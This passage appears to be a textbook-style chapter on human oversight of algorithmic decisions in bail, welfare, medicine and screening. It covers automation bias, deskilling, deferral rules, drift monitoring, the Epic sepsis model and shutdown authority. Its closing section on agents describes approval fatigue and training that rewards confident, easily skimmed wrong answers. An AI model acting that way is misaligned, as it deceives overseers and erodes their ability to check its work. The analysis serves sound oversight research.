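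Bail judges' own interests can affect how they respond to an algorithm's recommendation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. For defendants near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that recommendations change what judges risk when they make a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may find it easier to defend herself if the defendant is arrested again.

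Public pressure does not necessarily make judges more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before an election. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This differs from the research in which accountability reduced automation bias. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a detained one who would have committed none, so an election gives judges a reason to be cautious only about releasing people.

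Reviewing individual cases is also poor protection against a change to the system that management wants, because reviewers can fail to react to it. In June 2017, a US immigration detention tool stopped recommending release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, the tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override those recommendations. Supervisors partly offset even this small increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people. The officers may well have noticed the change and taken it as an instruction from above.

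### Loss of skill

The Allegheny screeners had learned their job without the tool. If years of working with a model weaken knowledge gained without one, reviewers will catch fewer errors. In the example at the start, if $h$ fell from 40% to 30%, the total number of errors would rise from 585 to 635.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor had the software. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the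 three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 examinations after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

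The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, so another change that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that there were several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marker and searched less carefully when the software was off. That would still harm patients, but a change of habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

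A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in detection without the software. They followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and matched more than 4,700 examinations, according to an October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who initially found adenomas in at least 25% of their patients improved, while those with lower rates stayed about the same. The editorial calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

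The studies disagree, and both are observational. Okumura and colleagues had the longer follow-up, which matters for a process that might take years, while Budzyń and colleagues covered more centres. A reviewer has to notice the software's mistakes, but neither group measured how often doctors do.

These studies also provide little evidence about beginners. Every doctor in the Polish study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and Okumura and colleagues did not study beginners as a separate group. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same question about child-welfare screeners who start work after the tool is introduced. Those screeners would have no earlier skill to lose, but they might never acquire the independent judgment that let their more experienced colleagues recognise a wrong score.

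## What would make case-by-case review effective?

A caseworker may recognise wrong scores and still prevent no harm, for instance because her agency ignores her overrides. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions for a reviewer from the aim of reducing risk, which Langer and colleagues later used. The reviewer needs causal power, meaning that she can change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the right action. She needs self-control, so that she can decide on that action and carry it out. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests suitable weight.

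Suppose the benefits agency's model selects for investigation the woman who moved three times to get away from a violent partner. One caseworker reads this in her file and cancels the investigation, but the software sends the letter anyway. He lacks only causal power. A second caseworker can cancel investigations, but her screen shows the score without the file, so she lacks epistemic access. A third knows he should cancel but is so short of sleep that he keeps dozing off and misses the deadline. A fourth has none of these problems but approves the investigation because her bonus depends on how many she opens.

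Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, comes close to the fourth case. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and produced debt notices, which staff were supposed to check. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), staff could in theory override the notices, but many sent them out without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

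Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so a reviewer who lacks one of them is not to blame for the harm she fails to prevent. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety driver had been looking down for six seconds, and that the car first warned her 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about a human reaction time. The law held her liable, but not Uber. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she could be responsible for not watching the road but not for reacting too slowly to the warning, and Uber could share the responsibility.

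These conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for confirming that it works, because they require "sufficient" power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much that is. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had the power to override and a report on each defendant, yet most of them did no better than chance, which nobody could have discovered by going through a list of conditions.

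### The limits of acting at the end

Most reviewers see a case after the model has finished with it. Chiodo and colleagues use computability theory to argue that this limits what reviewers can contribute. They represent the system as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle, here a person) a question and continue with the answer.

In "trivial monitoring", the person can stop the program but cannot influence its result in any other way. In an "endpoint action", the program asks one question, and the person's answer is the final output. In "involved interaction", the program can ask any number of questions, and each may depend on the earlier answers. If $f$ stands for the person's answers and $g$ for the decision that somebody needs, an endpoint action can only produce decisions of the form

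$$g(x)=f(q(x))$$

where $q(x)$ is the question that the program prepares from case $x$. A program that can ask many questions is free to ask just one and output the answer, so involved interaction can do everything an endpoint action can. The reverse does not hold.

Suppose a caseworker can tell whether a document is genuine, and a claim is valid only if all its documents are. If asking her is an endpoint action, the program can show her only one document, and her answer decides the claim. If 10% of documents are forgeries, independently of each other, and she finds one of four genuine, the chance that at least one of the others is forged is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. A program that can keep asking will show her all four and combine her answers, which determines whether the claim is valid without requiring any more skill from her.

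The argument sets an upper limit on what a perfectly reliable person could contribute. Real people get tired, and their biases can add up over many questions. Chiodo and colleagues point out that, for a computer, a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to one choice among $2^{20}$ options, which is more than a million and far too many for a human to choose among. They also acknowledge that a program could ask questions and ignore the answers, and that a long exchange makes it harder to explain the outcome or say who was responsible for it.

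Few experiments have tested whether people do better when they can question a model as they work. Nearly all the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' synthesis had the person act at the end, so its disappointing results are only weak evidence against letting caseworkers do this, and there is little evidence for it either.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A reviewer who sees every case spends most of her time on outputs that were already right, which she can only leave alone or make worse. The alternative is selective deferral, in which the system handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a person.

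Sterz and colleagues describe a deferral rule that uses prediction sets. For each case, the model produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 90%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one in the set, and a person chooses if there are several.

Developers commonly build the sets from past cases with known answers that they kept out of training. For each case they calculate $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They sort the $n$ results from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses they accept. For a new case $x$, the set is

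$$C(x)=\{\,y : 1-p_y(x)\le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 past cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th value. If that is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a model probability of at least 0.3. Suppose the agency sorts claims into overpaid, correct and underpaid. A claim with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 gets the single answer "overpaid", and the system acts on it. A claim with probabilities of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 gets two answers, "overpaid" and "correct", so it goes to a caseworker.

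A reviewer who adds errors when she checks every case can reduce them when the system defers only uncertain cases to her. The reviewer in the break-even calculation caught 40% of errors and overrode 3% of correct outputs, which raised the number of errors in 10,000 cases from 500 to 585. Suppose 1,500 of those cases are uncertain and contain 300 of the errors. If she reviews only these, she corrects 120 errors and creates 36, so the total falls to 416. At five minutes a case, she also works 125 hours instead of more than 800. But uncertain cases may be hard for her too. If she overrode 10% of the correct outputs among them, she would create 120 errors, as many as she corrected.

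The other 200 errors occur where the model was confident, and nobody sees them. The 90% guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it holds only on average across all cases. If 700 of 1,000 claims get a single answer, all 100 of the permitted misses could be among them, and one automatic decision in seven would be wrong. Drift can also break the guarantee, which assumes that new cases resemble past ones.

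An agency can look for confident errors by reviewing a sample of the automatic decisions. The EDPS recommends a sample that represents different groups of people, with more frequent checks where the risk is high. It also warns that the decisions have already taken effect by the time they are reviewed. A 5% sample of the 8,500 automatic cases would contain about 10 of the 200 errors, and the people affected by the other 190 would have to wait until somebody found and fixed the cause.

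### The MASAI trial

A Swedish randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested a related way to ration human attention. Normally two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In the trial, software first scored each image from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

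*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations were each read by one radiologist instead of two. That averages about 1.1 readings per woman, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in workload reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The review also reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI software and 5.0 without it, with no significant increase in false positives.

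Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis.

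| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that the new method would pass if the confidence interval ruled out a rate more than 20% higher, and its upper end of 1.18 is just inside that limit. AusDoc's headline goes further than this result, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no reduction.

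Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, did improve significantly ($p=0.031$), but extra detections raise it even if interval cancers stay the same. With 6.4 detected cancers and the old rate of 1.76 interval cancers, it would already have been about 78%. The trial recorded fewer large interval cancers with the software (38 against 48), but this was a descriptive comparison. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* presents the extra cancers found at screening as a sign of real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That seems plausible, but the interval cancer results don't establish it.

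MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can use a score to remove one of two reviewers from most cases. It does not measure what the remaining radiologist adds, because no group had its images read by software alone. ScreenTrustCAD, which applied several reading methods to the same women's images, included reading by software alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* quotes its result that software alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

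### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees a high-risk score first tends to notice the facts in the file that agree with it, which psychologists call anchoring. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among the experienced radiologists.

One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgment before the score appears. Sterz and colleagues note that forcing people to think for themselves partly counters anchoring but makes them like the system less. The record also shows how often she changes her mind after seeing the score and whether the changes are improvements. ScreenTrustCAD kept the judgments separate for longer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the software's results, and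 that any image with a high enough score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it.

Independent judgment is hard to combine with selective deferral. A caseworker who receives only uncertain cases knows before she opens a file that the model was unsure. An agency could hide the model's uncertainty by mixing in some cases where the model was confident, which would also give the agency the sample it needs to find errors the model made confidently.

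A second human reviewer can help too, but the result depends on the rule for combining the two judgments. Suppose two people like the reviewer in the deferral example see every case and judge independently. If either can override the model, they catch 64% of errors but override 5.9% of correct outputs, and the number of errors in 10,000 cases rises from 500 to about 741. If both must agree to override it, they catch only 16% of errors but almost never override a correct output, and the total falls to about 429. Real reviewers are less independent than this, since the same confusing file can mislead both.

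### Test cases with known answers

An agency that records only how often staff follow the model's recommendations learns little about their skill. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reasons to agree, or they may have barely looked at the cases.

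Planted test cases can distinguish the two. In security X-ray screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The benefits agency could likewise plant files with wrong scores, as long as its software prevented any letter from going to a real household. It would also have to plant files with correct scores, because a reviewer who overrides every score would catch every planted error.

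The agency needs quite a few files with planted errors. If a caseworker catches 8 of 20, her measured catch rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. If she catches 80 of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. Waiting for real errors instead would take far longer if the model were wrong in 1% of cases, and nobody would know for certain which outputs were wrong.

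The measured catch rate may still be too high. Planted errors make mistakes more common, which probably keeps staff more alert than usual (a good reason to keep planting them). Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors. The tests cover only mistakes that someone thought of, so a high catch rate on wrong addresses doesn't show whether staff would notice unfair treatment of lone parents.

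### Time and freedom to disagree

A caseworker who approves 200 investigations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, she can review only 40 a day, and the agency has to hire more people or send her fewer cases. Without a limit on cases per reviewer, an agency can formally meet all the other recommendations while its staff have too little time to read the files properly.

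Too many false alarms can do similar damage. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past AI-supported scanners and a manual second check. Early reports suggested human error. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired and lost faith in scanners that kept flagging harmless visitors. Similarly, radiologists in Germany's mammography screening programme read hundreds of images a week, most of them without signs of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

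A reviewer with enough time may still hesitate to override an algorithm's result. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

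Paperwork can discourage overrides. Suppose approval takes one click and an override requires a twenty-minute report. For a caseworker who has to finish 40 files in an eight-hour day, each report takes up the time allotted to more than one and a half files. Sterz and colleagues also suspect that people may leave a wrong output alone if they fear they cannot justify changing it. Abolishing reports altogether would be a mistake, since having to answer for a decision can reduce automation bias. It would be fairer to ask for brief reasons in a random sample of both approvals and overrides, and to judge staff by their results on test cases instead of how often they agree with the model.

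### Green's objection

Improvements like these presuppose that the agency should be using the tool. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals for particular tools. He argues that people mostly cannot do what such policies require of them, and that the policies make matters worse by making flawed tools seem safe. He uses "human oversight" to mean the review of individual predictions, so his criticism applies to case-by-case review.

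Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to guard against them. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so one that may not change any is useless. He argues that if the court did not trust COMPAS enough to let it influence a sentence, it should have kept the scores from judges.

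Reviewers also make convenient scapegoats. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had done sloppy work, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify a tool before using it in high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to show that the use should not be banned outright, that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision suits an algorithm. A trustworthy tool could make most decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone if the tool is untrustworthy and the decision needs much discretion. If only one of these is true, people should also decide alone, unless research shows that the tool improves their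 decisions.

The agency would then have to run experiments, first with laypeople and then with professionals, to show that its staff can oversee the tool. It would also have to plan how to monitor the staff afterwards. Finally, the public or an elected body would review the evidence and approve or reject the tool. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

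Sterz and colleagues answer the first part of Green's argument by citing cases in which operators caught machines' errors, and research on what helps them do so. They consider the evidence mixed. Green himself mentions the screeners in Allegheny County as an exception. The MASAI trial is a more recent one, at least in that radiologists with software found more cancers than radiologists without it. It also shows that a public service can produce the kind of evidence Green asks for, although the final results came more than three years after the last woman enrolled.

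That delay is a drawback of his proposal. In Vaccaro and colleagues' synthesis, people with AI did better on average than people alone, so strictly requiring proof could keep worse decisions in place for years. Green's experiments with laypeople would be quicker, but they tell us little about professionals who have information the model lacks. His claim that people cannot review predictions is too sweeping. The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because it does not depend on how well people review. Even if a caseworker caught every wrong score, we would still have to decide whether the agency should suspend a family's payments because of a prediction.

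### The Supervisor's recommendations

The EDPS accepts much of this. Citing Green, it recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and it says that authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to correct them. For systems that people oversee, it recommends many measures, and the table matches the main ones with Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Some of the matches and most of the difficulties are inferences.

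| Measure | Condition it mainly supports | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time for each case | Epistemic access | Needs more staff or fewer cases |
| No penalty for overriding | Causal power, fitting intentions | Informal pressure is hard to detect |
| Training with examples of failures | Epistemic access | Reduces automation bias but does not remove it |
| Explanations of outputs | Epistemic access | Can make a wrong output more convincing |
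| A second reviewer | Epistemic access, self-control | May simply defer to the first |
| Attention checks and planted cases | Self-control | Cover only the errors that someone planned |
| Feedback from people affected | Epistemic access | Depends on people noticing and reporting harm |

The case for explanations is the weakest. The EDPS includes them among its measures but also lists the belief that they improve oversight as a flawed assumption. In a 2021 experiment it cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients and chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Patients and claimants still need explanations to challenge decisions, but an agency shouldn't count them as a safeguard against its reviewers' mistakes until it has tested them.

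The EDPS also wants outside auditors to examine how staff use a system. It presents Laux's institutionalised distrust as a way to design oversight on the assumption that overseers can fail. It calls for standard measures of how well oversight works but does not define any. Two obvious measures to start with would be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override.

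## How is a model watched once it is in use, and who can stop it?

Planted files test the people who review a model's outputs but reveal little about whether the model is getting worse, so an agency also needs analysts who track aggregate statistics on the running system. Some of these statistics are available the same day because they require only the inputs and the scores. Error rates can't be calculated until somebody knows the right answers.

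### Shifts in inputs and scores

Suppose the benefits agency sorts its claims into three bands. At launch, 60% of claims had low scores, 30% had medium scores and 10% had high scores. After the housing reform that made half the city move, the shares are 45%, 35% and 20%. The population stability index (PSI) turns this change into one number:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of claims in band $i$ at launch and $a_i$ is the share now. The bands contribute 0.043, 0.008 and 0.069, so the PSI is 0.12. No contribution can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By a common convention in credit scoring, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

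The convention does not adjust for the number of cases. With ten bands and a large reference group, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 in a batch of 100 claims, compared with 0.009 in a batch of 1,000. An agency that calculated the index every week for a small district would get many false alarms.

The agency still needs some measure of this kind. It investigates the 5,000 highest-scoring claims each year, so the number of investigations stays the same even if the share of high scores doubles.

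Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and found dozens of such measures, many of which analysts can also apply to single inputs, such as changes of address. They point out that a shift in the data may not affect a model's accuracy. A model can also become less accurate when the data has not shifted. If a new law lets some households keep money that used to count as an overpayment, the claims and scores look the same as before and the PSI is zero, but the model is now wrong about those households.

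### Error rates

When investigations finish, the analysts can compare the results with the predictions. The agency completes about 417 investigations a month, and normally 30% find an overpayment. That share varies by chance from month to month, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, might raise an alarm when the share is more than three standard errors from 30%, which here means below 23% or above 37%. A fall to 12% would trigger the alarm in the first month, but a fall to 27% could go unnoticed for a long time.

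Problems in small groups are harder to detect. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model is wrong in 5% of cases, and its error rate for one group of patients rises to 7%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a two-sided test against the known rate of 5%, the number of confirmed diagnoses it needs from that group is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}+0.84\sqrt{0.07\times0.93}}{0.07-0.05}\right)^2\approx 1{,}030$$

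If 40 patients from the group get a confirmed diagnosis each month, this takes more than two years. If the hospital doesn't know the old rate and has to compare the group with other patients, it needs about 2,200 cases from each.

Watching many groups makes this worse. With 20 independent groups and no real change in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The hospital can bring that chance below 5% by using a stricter test for each group, but then it needs about 1,900 cases per group. Reading the errors may be quicker, since five similar mistakes can reveal a cause long before the change in the error rate is statistically significant.

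It helps to decide in advance what will count as a bad result. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example plan with a quarterly review of the model's AUROC by subgroup and of its calibration. If the model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Under the plan, the hospital must validate the model again if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10%. Such plans seem to be rare. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with plans for surveillance after deployment.

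### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Some outcomes are known too late to be useful for monitoring a model. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests that a hospital using a model to predict 30-day survival could also check how well the model predicts 5-day survival. A drop in 5-day performance would be a warning, but the model could get worse at predicting later deaths while its 5-day performance stayed good.

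Other outcomes are never known, because the agency learns whether a claim was overpaid only if it investigates, and it uses the model's scores to decide which claims to investigate. Of 3,000 overpayments, the investigators find 1,500. Suppose a new kind of mistake adds 1,000 overpayments, all in claims with low scores. The investigators still find overpayments in 30% of the claims they check, so the chart looks normal, but they now find 37.5% of all overpayments instead of 50%. To detect the change, the agency would have to investigate some low-scoring claims at random. A sample of 500 would turn up about 13 overpayments instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the agency would need a larger sample or several years of sampling.

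Monitoring is hardest when a prediction changes its own outcome. Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating. Doctors treat them all, which prevents half of the 40 expected cases, and the hospital records 20. The model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, though it would have looked accurate if doctors had ignored it. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will give similar patients a risk of about 20%. Doctors may then stop treating them, and about 40 in every 100 would deteriorate.

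When doctors act on a model's prediction, their treatment can change the outcome, which makes it hard to tell whether the prediction was accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes this as a particularly difficult problem, and Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call the doctors' actions "confounding medical interventions". Withholding treatment from some high-risk patients would show their risk without it, but would usually be unethical. At a minimum, a hospital should record who saw each prediction and what they did in response, so that analysts can try to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

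### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but its AUROC in this test was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. To see what the model added to doctors' existing care, the researchers also counted the patients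 with sepsis it identified who had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how Epic labelled sepsis. Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, reports an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, given its definition of sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

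The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that later studies found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A single validation at the developer's test sites could not have revealed these differences between hospitals.

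In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025 at four US health systems. The second version ran live, while the first calculated scores that staff did not see.

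| Result across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This is an improvement, and an audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group with unusually poor results after adjusting for differences in sepsis rates. But the score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

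False alarms are still a burden. For each correct warning of sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Hiding repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make any of them more accurate. The test also excluded up to 30% of sepsis cases because those patients developed sepsis within an hour, before the blood count that the model needs for reliable scores was available.

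The 2026 results may look slightly too good because some alerts may have helped create the sepsis cases that confirmed them, the reverse of the example of the 100 treated patients. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis included those orders. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

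By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results appeared, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still used the first. Publishing evidence that a model works poorly does not remove it from use unless someone at each hospital is responsible for responding.

### Approving updates in advance

If a manufacturer needs a new approval every time it replaces or retrains a medical model, it may leave a bad model in place, but without any new approvals, the original one soon refers to a model that nobody uses. The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. According to FDA guidance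 quoted in *SMART*, it should document each change.

Suppose the maker of a sepsis model gets permission to retrain it every year on local records under an agreed plan. The plan might require an AUROC of at least 0.80 on recent cases held back from training, and that the AUROC not fall by more than 0.03 in any large group of patients. If the new version fails either test, the hospital keeps the old one. Extending the model to children would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

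Separate versions make this kind of testing possible. A model that learns from every new patient changes before anyone can test it on a second patient. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) proposes testing such a model on each new case as it arrives, but says the idea needs more research.

A change-control plan permits updates to a model but doesn't require anyone to check whether one is needed. If the plan measures success against a bad label, each new version can pass while repeating the old mistake. In the sepsis case, retrained versions could have passed for years under a plan based on billing codes without exposing the problem.

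### Who may intervene

The right response to a bad result depends on its cause. The table gives one way for the benefits agency to divide the authority.

| Action | When it helps | What must be ready | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model to some claims | It has become unreliable for one group, such as recent movers | Another way to select the excluded claims | Analyst on duty |
| Roll back to an earlier version | An update introduced a fault | A working copy that accepts current data | Analyst on duty |
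| Retrain | The population or the rules have changed | Recent labels from fair investigations | Modelling team, with the benefits director's approval |
| Switch off | Harm is serious or the cause is unknown | A selection method that needs no scores | Any senior analyst or caseworker |

Rolling back to an earlier version does not help against drift, because that version was trained on even older data. As in training, restarting a model should require higher-level approval than stopping it.

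An organisation that buys its model has fewer options. The first Epic model had fixed weights, so a hospital that found it inaccurate could not retrain it, only ignore its alerts or stop using it. Singh called for more open-source models that hospitals could easily test, and turn off if useless.

An organisation may be unable to do without a model even when turning it off is technically easy. Wong and colleagues (2026) could not compare the two sepsis models in the fairest way, which was to run both without sending alerts, because the four health systems depended on the models for patient care. A hospital that cannot do without alerts during a planned study will probably struggle to do without them in an emergency. There is little other direct evidence on how often organisations become this dependent on a model.

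The benefits agency can still switch its model off, but nobody wants to. The agency finds 1,500 overpayments a year with the model and would find 150 by random selection. A manager who switches the model off therefore misses about 26 overpayments a week, and has to explain this to a ministry that has budgeted for the recovered money. The harm from leaving it on falls on claimants, who may not know the model exists. Over the years, the agency may also have lost the staff who knew how to choose claims by reading them.

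One remedy is to practise using the fallback. If the agency selected claims at random on one working day a month, it would find about 65 fewer overpayments a year. But staff would know that the fallback works, and the agency could use the 240 randomly chosen investigations to check what the model misses. A hospital cannot choose patients for sepsis treatment at random, but it can keep an older screening method in use on some wards and train staff to take over when the alerts stop.

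### Agents and approval fatigue

An agent is harder to oversee because it acts so often. Suppose the agency uses an agent to answer claimants' letters, and the agent takes 600 actions an hour, such as opening files, searching records and editing drafts. A caseworker who spent ten seconds approving each action would need 100 minutes for every hour of the agent's work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people respond to such demands by approving without paying close attention, which developers call approval fatigue. The person has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan and foreseeing what each step might cause, using long records that appear faster than she can read them. She also does less of the underlying work herself and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight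 degrades the overseer". They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the irony that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

They add that developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and train later versions on them. When the people comparing two answers about benefits checked the rules in 30% of cases, the reward model scored the confident wrong answer 0.85 higher. If these people get tired and check only 10%, that answer wins 90% of the time and the gap grows to $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$. Training then pushes the agent more strongly towards confident, easily skimmed answers, which are even harder to check carefully.

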